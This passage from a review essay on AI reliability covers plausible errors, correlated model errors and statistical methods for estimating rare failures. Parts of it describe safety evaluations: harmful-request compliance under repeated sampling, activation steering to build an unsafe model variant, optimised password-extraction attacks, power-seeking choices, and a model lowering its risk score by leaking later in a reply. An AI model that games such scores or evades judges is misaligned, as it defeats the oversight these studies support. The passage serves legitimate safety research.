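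Plausible errors may be easy to fix once someone has pointed them out. Pădurean, Riegel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. When an AI assistant produced a correct program, the researchers' software usually inserted a small, realistic bug before the student saw it. Students were more likely to succeed on their next attempt after an inserted bug than after one of the assistant's own failures, which often came from unclear instructions. But failing tests revealed every bug, so students never had to decide whether a program was wrong. The altered programs were also designed to be close to a working solution, which made the bugs easier to fix as well as harder to notice.

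### Wrong advice and missing text in medicine

Medical experiments show how far people follow wrong advice, but they seldom separate how convincing the advice is from how much people trust its source. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

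These radiologists could have recognised many of the errors without the AI's suggestion, so the errors did not have to be subtle to be accepted. The experiment measured trust in a source that had just been right ten times in a row, and did not vary the wording of the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent, confident language makes people more likely to accept wrong advice.

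According to another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, and explanations do not consistently help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The review also cites a simulated diagnosis task in which 223 health professionals were less accurate when given wrong AI advice than when working unaided.

Human review can still remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, cites a study in which human editing reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be especially hard for reviewers to find, because a note that leaves out an allergy can still read well.

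## Measurements of how language model errors change as models improve

The experiments on checkers mostly took the errors as given, or changed them on purpose, as Wen and colleagues did with RLHF. Whether successive generations of language models have also moved from frequent, obvious errors to rare, plausible ones is a separate question.

### From non-answers to wrong answers

The best-known evidence that language model errors have changed as models improved is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The study covered 32 models from 2020 to 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from the open BLOOM project. Some were raw models, trained only to continue text. Others were also trained to follow instructions, often with human feedback.

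The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled words, named the largest city near another city, answered science questions and carried out office tasks such as rearranging a schedule. Each task came in 15 wordings. Zhou and colleagues rated every question by the share of people expected to fail it, and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals and text that nobody could interpret as an answer.

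Larger models with more instruction training were right more often. But non-answers almost disappeared by GPT-4, and wrong answers took much of their place, so the models with this training gave more wrong answers than the raw models. The error rate fell if non-answers count as errors. Reviewers probably missed a larger share of the errors, though, because a non-answer is harder to overlook than a wrong answer.

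The models improved mostly on difficult questions. GPT-4 beat its predecessor on questions of medium and high difficulty, but not clearly on easy ones. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right. The main exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where its answers were nearly perfect up to medium difficulty. The models also didn't decline to answer much more often as questions got harder. Users therefore had almost no range of questions, easy or hard, in which a wrong answer was unlikely.

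In a second study, people judged whether the models' answers were correct. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions and to many of the anagrams, which are quick to check. They often accepted wrong answers to other questions, even ones they could recognise as hard.

These results are partly out of date, because none of the models used outside tools or the long step-by-step reasoning that later became standard. Most of the checkers were not experts, and many science questions were too hard for the general public, so a chemist would presumably have caught more of the wrong answers about chemistry. Zhou and colleagues also had no data on how often real users ask such questions, but they point out that nobody used the earliest models for addition, because those models failed so often. People use models more as they improve, which increases N, the amount of use in the formula for harm.

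### What newer models get right

Developers tend to retire a benchmark once models score 90% to 95% on it, assuming that faulty questions cause the remaining errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on samples from 15 older benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave each question to several models, examined by hand every question that any model got wrong, and corrected or removed the faulty ones. On SVAMP, a set of simple maths problems, this cut the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3. On the somewhat harder GSM8K, about half of the apparent errors were real.

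The table shows how many errors three OpenAI models made on some of the cleaned sets. The o1 model, the newest of the three, reasons at length before answering.

| Cleaned benchmark | Questions | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step arithmetic | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple maths problems (SVAMP) | 273 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Primary school maths (GSM8K) | 274 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| High school maths | 268 | 24 | 20 | 1 |
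| Facts from tables | 173 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| What a pronoun refers to | 195 | 27 | 12 | 5 |

Vendrow and colleagues tested models from January 2025 or earlier, and o1, at its highest reasoning setting, made no errors on ten of the 15 benchmarks. The finding that models are not error-free on any range of easy tasks therefore no longer holds in general. But the three simplest maths sets contain just 421 questions in total, so by the rule of three, o1's perfect record on them shows only that its error rate on such questions is below about 0.7%.

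Some of the remaining errors were very hard to anticipate. One problem asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 67 classes of 66 students. The answer is exactly 737, but a 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 738, explaining that it had to round up because a fraction of a bus is impossible. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. The error follows a pattern, but few reviewers would think to check problems with prime answers, and both the number and the explanation look sensible. Other errors were much easier to spot. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time.

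The wording of a prompt also still affects whether models succeed. Zhou and colleagues described how a model might fail to "Add 3913 and 92" and then succeed with "3913 + 92 =". They found that extra training made models less sensitive to such changes, though not everywhere. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured how much of this sensitivity remained in 46 newer and older models. They took 541 tasks with instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words, and added nine variants of each. Some variants only rephrased the task, while others changed a detail or added another instruction.

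| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks failed in the original wording | 38.4% | 4.1% |
| Tasks failed in at least one of the ten versions | 72.1% | 21.6% |
| Tasks passed in the original wording but failed in a variant | 33.7% | 17.5% |

A tester who tried only the original wording of each task would have overlooked 47% of the tasks on which GPT-3.5 Turbo was unreliable and 81% of those on which GPT-5 was unreliable. The number of overlooked tasks still fell by about half, because GPT-5 was unreliable on far fewer tasks. The comparison may exaggerate how much a tester misses by using a single wording, since some variants were probably harder than the original and developers may have trained their models on the published originals.

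### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why wrong answers often look right. A language model first learns from a huge body of text, and it learns to avoid misspellings because spelling follows patterns. It can't work out someone's birthday from a pattern, so if the text hardly mentions the date, the model has no way to tell it from the 364 wrong ones. The errors that survive this stage therefore tend to resemble true statements.

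Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate is, roughly, at least twice the rate at which it would misjudge statements in an even mix of valid and invalid ones. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the result is close to the Good–Turing estimate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

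Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

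Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 out of 100 questions and have a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One leaves those 30 blank and scores 70. The other guesses and scores 76 on average, so it looks more accurate, but it also gives its user 24 wrong answers, while the first model gives none.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a model that is right with probability q should answer only when

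q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to q > t

With t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point. The cautious model still scores 70, while the guesser drops to 52.

This argument about incentives doesn't measure how many errors benchmark scoring has caused. But it fits the findings of Zhou and colleagues, who also suspected that training had penalised answers that sounded uncertain. Better models can still avoid some of these errors. Kalai and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", whereas DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 counted letters reliably.

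### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Each date looked plausible by itself, but anyone who asked twice would have seen that the answers disagreed.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from an Anthropic research programme, measured this kind of variation. They usually gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

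error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its individual answers differ from their average. The study defines "error-incoherence" as total variance divided by total error across all the questions. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and one whose errors come entirely from variance scores 1.

A simple case shows how the measure behaves. Suppose a model picks one particular wrong option with probability q and otherwise answers correctly. If error is the squared distance between the chosen and the correct option, each coded as a list of zeros with a single one, then the average error is 2q and bias² is 2q². Incoherence is therefore

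(2q − 2q²) / 2q = 1 − q

A question that the model always gets wrong has an incoherence score of 0, while one that it gets wrong once in 20 attempts scores 0.95. High incoherence may therefore mean only that a model now usually answers correctly on questions it used to fail.

If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, one test will reveal the error, but comparing repeated answers won't. If the wrong answer comes up once in 20 attempts, a single test will probably miss it, but someone who asks many times may see the answers disagree.

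The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning and on programming tasks that took more actions. Hägele and colleagues found this in Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 models. Hard questions usually take longer, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median were considerably more incoherent than the shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

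Model size had a less consistent effect. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, and the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error.

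Most criticism of the paper concerned its conclusion that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM (2026) objected that a model with very little error, nearly all of it variance, would count as highly incoherent but could still be extremely capable and dangerous. RobertM also argued that in most of the experiments, incoherence stayed level or fell as models got larger.

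Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the effect of size was complex but that the effect of length was extremely robust. He added that developers work to reduce total error, not to change its split between bias and variance, so the split may well persist. He also apologised for a hasty blog post about the paper, and his revised version describes the link between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent. A member of the team, commenting on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had studied.

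*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenged the link between longer reasoning and more scattered errors. For many questions, a long chain of reasoning can probably justify more answers than a short one, so the link might reflect the questions and not the models. If so, making a model reason for longer need not make its errors more scattered. When Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets, incoherence fell slightly in all but one model. A tester could still expect more scattered errors on questions that call for long reasoning.

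*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argued that incoherence has at least three different causes, each needing its own remedy. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, raised the case of a model whose answers stay consistent with one another but gradually drift from the truth. This drift would show up as bias on questions with known answers, but Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an answer key, which open-ended work lacks. Kinne founded a venture that detects such drift, and so has a commercial interest in the issue.

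When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from one of the OpenAI models, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts, but bias did not change. Removing bias requires a checker that makes different mistakes from the model's. An agent also can't average a payment it has already sent with other attempts, though it could compare several plans before acting.

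### Whether a second model can do the checking

Separately written programs can fail together, which makes them less useful as such checkers for one another than engineers once hoped. In Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs. Nearly all were extremely reliable individually, but they failed together far more often than would be expected by chance. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea of using separately written programs this way is attracting interest again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program.

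Language models also tend to make the same errors as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested models from five companies, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 100 questions in two languages. The models were right 97.7% of the time. Of their 23 errors, 16 were on just five questions, and on each of those, every model that erred picked the same wrong option. A specialist might have predicted some of the errors, because they were concentrated in multistep probability problems and facts that had changed over time, but a second model would have been a poor check on the first.

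A majority vote among models doesn't correct errors that most of them share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

Faulty questions could explain part of this agreement. If the answer key is wrong, good models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. The cleaned benchmarks show how common such faults can be. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible causes of the shared, confident errors it found in models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but its sample of 46 questions was too small to determine the cause. Senior geneticists had reviewed the new questions in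 the genetics test, so faults are a less likely explanation there.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much shared errors matter. Suppose two models check the same false claims, with miss rates m₁ and m₂, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is zero if they are independent. The share of false claims that both accept is

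m₁m₂ + ρ × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

The first term is what independent checkers would miss together, and the second is the extra from shared errors. For two equally good checkers, the formula gives:

| Miss rate of each checker | Correlation | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 9.0% |
| 30% | 0.26 | 14.5% |
| 30% | 0.36 | 16.6% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |

The correlations of 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured among 15 open models. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to tell whether it treats a claim as true. Choosing a checker from another family lowered the correlation but barely reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, this share was slightly higher for pairs from different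 families. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models matters much more than whether they come from different developers.

The formula also limits how far shared errors can cancel the benefit of better checkers. In the table, cutting both miss rates from 30% to 20% reduces joint misses from 16.6% to 9.8% if the correlation stays at 0.36. The correlation would have to rise to nearly 0.8 to undo that gain.

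Gorbett and colleagues also looked for shared errors without an answer key by asking models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both statements, they must both be wrong about the same one. But models trained to be consistent rarely contradict themselves. If two such models accept the false statement and reject the true one, this method can't distinguish their shared error from agreement on the correct answer.

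## Trials of methods for estimating failures too rare to sample

A second model may catch some errors, but a developer also needs to know how often the first one fails. By the rule of three, showing that a failure happens less than once in a billion uses takes about three billion tests without a failure. Researchers have looked for methods that need far fewer tests. Some make failures common in the test, then adjust the estimate to account for this. Others measure how close a system comes to failing and extrapolate from the near misses.

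### Importance sampling

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of a company's invoices is in a foreign currency, and that its program gets 2% of those wrong and all the others right. The overall error rate is then 1 in 50,000, and a random sample of 1,000 invoices has a 98% chance of containing no errors. If the company instead tests 500 foreign invoices and 500 domestic ones, it can expect to find about ten errors, but it has to correct for the high share of foreign invoices in the sample to estimate the overall error rate.

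Importance sampling does this by giving each failure a weight. If f(x) is the chance of meeting input x in real use and g(x) is the chance of drawing it in the test, then after n tests

failure probability ≈ (1/n) × the sum of f(x)/g(x) over the inputs that failed

Foreign invoices make up half of the test but only a thousandth of real use, so each error on a foreign invoice gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Ten errors in 1,000 tests then give the correct error rate of 10 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. With plain random sampling, the company would need about 500,000 invoices to find ten errors.

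The estimate is right on average, but it can be far off if failures also occur where the tester seldom looks. Suppose the program also gets 1 in 10,000 domestic invoices wrong, which raises the true error rate to about 0.00012. The 500 domestic invoices have a 95% chance of containing no errors, and then the estimate stays near 0.00002, a sixth of the true rate. If they contain one error, its weight is about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 0.002, roughly 17 times the true rate.

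### Splitting

Splitting doesn't require the tester to know in advance which inputs fail. It does require a score that rises as the system gets closer to failing. The tester sets a series of thresholds, L₁, L₂ and so on up to Lₖ, and uses the fact that

P(failure) = P(score passes L₁) × P(passes L₂, given L₁) × … × P(failure, given Lₖ)

In a typical version, the tester runs 1,000 inputs, keeps the 100 with the highest scores and takes the lowest of those scores as a threshold. The tester then makes small random changes to the 100 inputs until there are 1,000 again, rejecting any change that takes an input below the threshold, and repeats the process with the new set. Each stage reaches events a tenth as likely as the one before, so six stages reach a one-in-a-million event. This takes about 5,500 tests, whereas a million random tests would produce the event only once on average. The changes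 must also favour common inputs over unusual ones in the right proportion, or the surviving inputs would no longer represent real use.

Splitting does not work when nothing leads up to the failure. If a program misreads one supplier's invoices and reads all the others equally well, the 100 highest-scoring inputs are no closer to the failure than the rest.

### Trials on very small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center, set up a benchmark for such methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used tiny language models with one, two or four layers, and fed them random strings of tokens of eight types, such as Spanish words or pieces of Python code. The stand-in for a failure was the model's top choice for the next token being one particular token. They ran 4.3 billion inputs of each type to measure how often each token was the top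 choice, and selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then used each method to estimate those probabilities from about 65,000 runs of the model, in which plain sampling would almost never produce the token.

Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling. One made helpful tokens more likely at each position separately, and the other took a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time.

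Another method, activation-based extrapolation, can estimate the token's probability without finding any input that produces it. It uses activations, the lists of numbers inside the model just before it chooses a token. Wu and Hilton split each activation into two parts, one along a direction important for the target token and the other containing everything else. They combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and calculated what share would produce the token. This gives the right answer only if the two parts vary independently. More samples improved the estimates up to a point, but they remained worse than those from importance sampling, so the error evidently came from the independence assumption.

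The table shows the average loss, where lower is better:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Activation-based extrapolation | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, each position separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The loss is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The best result on the four-layer model, 1.48, is therefore about the score of a method whose estimates are all ten times too high.

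Even these scores overstated the methods' accuracy, because Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. They did this because importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero, for which the loss is infinite. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They repeated the comparison without the adjustment, using a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

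They also added their own method, which applies splitting to activations instead of text. Its score is the gap between the target token and the model's first choice. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation-based extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, extrapolation did better than splitting because it usually overestimated. The best method therefore depends on whether the user is more worried about missing a danger or raising a false alarm.

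The scores for the rarest tokens are uncertain. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so Parulekar and Liu estimate an error of about 48% in its "true" probability. They also warn that activations reached by splitting may not correspond to any text someone could type.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation despite its weaker results because search can't find every failure. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate the probability as zero, but treating the outputs as random makes the probability easy to calculate. A developer could also train a model to lower the estimated probability of a failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to training on failures already found,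 whereas extrapolation might reduce failures that nobody can find.

### Many answers to the same request

Because language models answer partly at random, a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply on another attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models. They looked first at each model's single most likely answer, and then at 10,000 random answers to each request. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer:

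| Model | Most likely answer only | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To estimate these small probabilities with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding to its internal activity a pattern associated with harmful answers. They drew answers from the unsafe version and weighted each one by the original model's probability of giving it, divided by the unsafe version's probability. Harmful answers that the original would hardly ever give therefore count very little. If the two models differed too much, a few enormous weights would dominate the estimate, so the researchers could switch back to the original model partway through an answer.

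With 500 answers, the method could estimate probabilities of a harmful answer of around 1 in 10,000. Five hundred ordinary answers would have only a 5% chance of including one that rare. Overall, the method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer. Some of its estimates were far lower, down to a few in a trillion, but the experiment's 10,000 ordinary answers were too few to check those, because they would almost certainly contain no example.

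The probabilities also depended heavily on wording. Another model reworded each request in 25 ways that were not designed to trick the target model. For one request, the most effective rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore poorly predict how often a model will answer harmfully when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

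Angell and colleagues then used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were fairly accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request probably had rewordings in both groups. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on entirely new requests.

### Commercial models

The unsafe version requires access to a model's weights, which most companies keep secret. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) instead used splitting, which needs only prompts and answers. It studied two failures that waste computing power: extremely long answers and endless repetition. For long answers, the score is the number of tokens.

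One run tested how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, produced an answer of at least 6,000 tokens:

| Stage | Length threshold | Share of the stage's prompts that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 492 tokens | 10% |
| 2 | 1,022 tokens | 10% |
| 3 | 2,243 tokens | 10% |
| 4 | 6,000 tokens | 23.3% |

Multiplying the shares gives 0.000233, or about 1 in 4,300. The run took 3,700 tests, and the same number of plain samples would have produced fewer than one such answer on average. The estimate for Claude was about 1 in 3,000 with a limit of 20,000 tokens and high reasoning effort. The estimate for GPT-5.4 at its highest effort was about 1.3%, from 1,900 tests.

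These figures don't show that GPT-5.4 is more likely to ramble in ordinary use, because the prompts were random 40-token strings drawn from a small open model's vocabulary, and Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of them. Switching to another model's vocabulary changed some estimates for the open models by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues describe the results as a controlled comparison between models, not as estimates of how often the failures happen in deployment. In four settings with open models, averages over five runs agreed with direct sampling, but Eshra and colleagues don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer events.

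Answer length is an unusually convenient measure because a program can count tokens without understanding the answer, and an answer of 2,000 tokens is clearly closer to the limit than one of 500. There is no such obvious measure for plausible wrong answers.

### Forecasting from near misses

If a test produces no failures, the developer can still ask which inputs came closest. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, used the near misses to predict the worst case among a much larger number of inputs. Their method uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample:

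1. For each of m test inputs, estimate q, the probability that the model fails on it, and convert this into a risk score, −ln(−ln q). The score rises with q, from about −2.4 when q is 1 in 100,000 to 0.37 when it is one half.
2. Rank the scores. About i/(m + 1) of all inputs should score at least as high as the i-th highest.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: ln(share of inputs that score higher) = a × score + b.
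4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of inputs expected in deployment, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

Suppose the highest of 1,000 test inputs has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the tenth highest has one of 1 in 100,000, and the others in between lie on the line. Extending it gives:

| Rarity of the input | Failure probability on that input |
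|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (tenth highest in the test) | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (highest in the test) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 360 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 110 |

Sampling one answer to each test input would probably have revealed no failures. But across a million inputs, the model is forecast to fail on the worst one about once in 110 attempts.

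Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the right answer 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

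The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which is much larger than one would expect from these percentages. If both results cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test requests to 1.3 with 1,000.

The method did better at forecasting how often a model would choose a misaligned option, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of about 15%. However, many of those probabilities were already high, which left them less room to rise.

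In most of the tests on dangerous information, a response counted as a failure only if it gave one particular sentence chosen in advance, so the same information in other words didn't count. This allowed the probabilities to be calculated with little compute. Importance sampling could provide a more realistic measure, and Angell and colleagues present their method partly as a way to do this. Jones and colleagues also never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and they always drew the test and deployment inputs from the same source.

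### When the line bends

The forecast relies on the highest scores having an exponential tail, in which inputs that are ten times rarer score higher by a fixed amount. In a Pareto tail, inputs that are ten times rarer score higher by a fixed factor. Both tails below agree on everything that a test of 1,000 inputs is likely to reveal:

| Rarity of the input | Score with an exponential tail | Score with a Pareto tail |
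|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 125 | 125 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 225 | 625 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 425 | 15,625 |

A tester who fitted a straight line to the first two rows would predict a score of 425 for the worst of a million inputs. With the Pareto tail, the real score would be 37 times higher. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast tends to be too low when the tail is heavier than exponential and too high when it is lighter.

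A worse problem arises when deployment contains a kind of input that the test set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum imagine that 1 prompt in 100 million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would have a 1% chance of including such a prompt, while a deployment of ten billion would include about 100. The line would fit the ordinary prompts well without predicting the dangerous ones. A better formula wouldn't help if scores on ordinary prompts carry little information about scores on the rare ones.

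The forecast also failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast how likely a model would be to begin its reply to the worst prompt with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the highest probability among 2,050 prompts was about 60 times the forecast made from 250 others. A developer would usually have to extrapolate much further than from 250 prompts to 2,050.

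### Training a model so that its failures can be forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set. They forecast the deployment set's highest scores from the test set and adjust the model to make the forecast more accurate.

A model can also become easier to forecast by becoming worse. In one run without a safeguard, the forecast improved but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses only adjustments that lower a risk score.

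One trial used a game in which a small language model has to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised against the model, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training the model to make its failures easier to forecast reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new passwords, so a typical error became nearly eight times smaller. Ordinary safety training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about as much, but reduced the squared error less than sixfold. A model can therefore become much safer without its remaining risk becoming equally easy to forecast.

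The advantage was less clear in a second experiment, in which an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. The new method reduced the squared error 14-fold, while simply training the agent to do better reduced it 15-fold. The new method outperformed this training only after the researchers also corrected each forecast for its usual bias, when the reductions were 52-fold for the new method and 26-fold for the training.

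With the toxic prompts, the first attempts ruined the models' replies. A version that changed the models as little as possible kept the replies normal and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. Overall, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, making a typical error a little more than half its previous size.

A model could also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply, after the part the score covers. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and trained versions of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, and the trained version leaked it in none.

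The largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. A more basic limitation is that the training sets contained the rare attacks. They tested new passwords and new grids, but only kinds of danger included in the training. The method may make known kinds of failure easier to forecast from a small test, but developers can't train a model on a kind of failure they have never seen.

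### A way to recognise the failure, and a path to it

All these methods need a way to recognise a failure. In the trials this was usually easy, because the failure was a particular token, an offensive word or a very long answer. Angell and colleagues used another language model to judge whether answers were harmful. They warn that such judges make mistakes, and that a capable misaligned model might produce harmful answers that a judge doesn't detect.

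Importance sampling can precisely estimate how often a judge marks answers wrong, but that rate may differ from how often they are wrong. The judge's misses and false alarms distort the estimate, as a grader's do in ordinary testing, and drawing more answers does not remove the distortion.

The methods also need some path towards the failure:

- Importance sampling needs a source of inputs or answers in which failures are common.
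- Splitting needs a score that rises gradually.
- Forecasting needs near misses of every important kind.
- Activation-based extrapolation replaces the search with an assumption about how the model's internal activity varies.

The newer invoice program sometimes enters the subtotal instead of the total. If it assigns a probability to each amount it might enter, the company could use the probability of the subtotal as a risk score and forecast the worst case among next year's invoices. But someone has to know beforehand that the program confuses the two amounts, and which figure on each test invoice is the subtotal. The score would not measure the risk that the program might pay the wrong supplier.

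### When a few failures do most of the harm

Estimating the harm from a system's failures requires both the failure rate and c, the average harm per escaped error. If risk scores have a heavy tail, the worst input is more dangerous than forecast. Harm per error can separately have a heavy tail, which makes c hard to measure even when failures are plentiful.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 errors costs $1 million and the rest cost $100 each. The average is about $1,100, but no sample of 200 errors can give an estimate close to that. A company that examines 200 has an 82% chance of seeing only $100 errors, and it would then estimate the average at $100, one-eleventh of the true figure. Even one $1 million error in the sample would raise the estimate to about $5,100, nearly five times the true figure.

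Real costs would vary more smoothly, but the same thing happens if they have a Pareto tail. If errors that are ten times rarer cost r times as much, where r is less than 10, the worst 1 in 10ᵏ errors account for (r/10)ᵏ of the total cost. The table compares two such tails with an exponential one:

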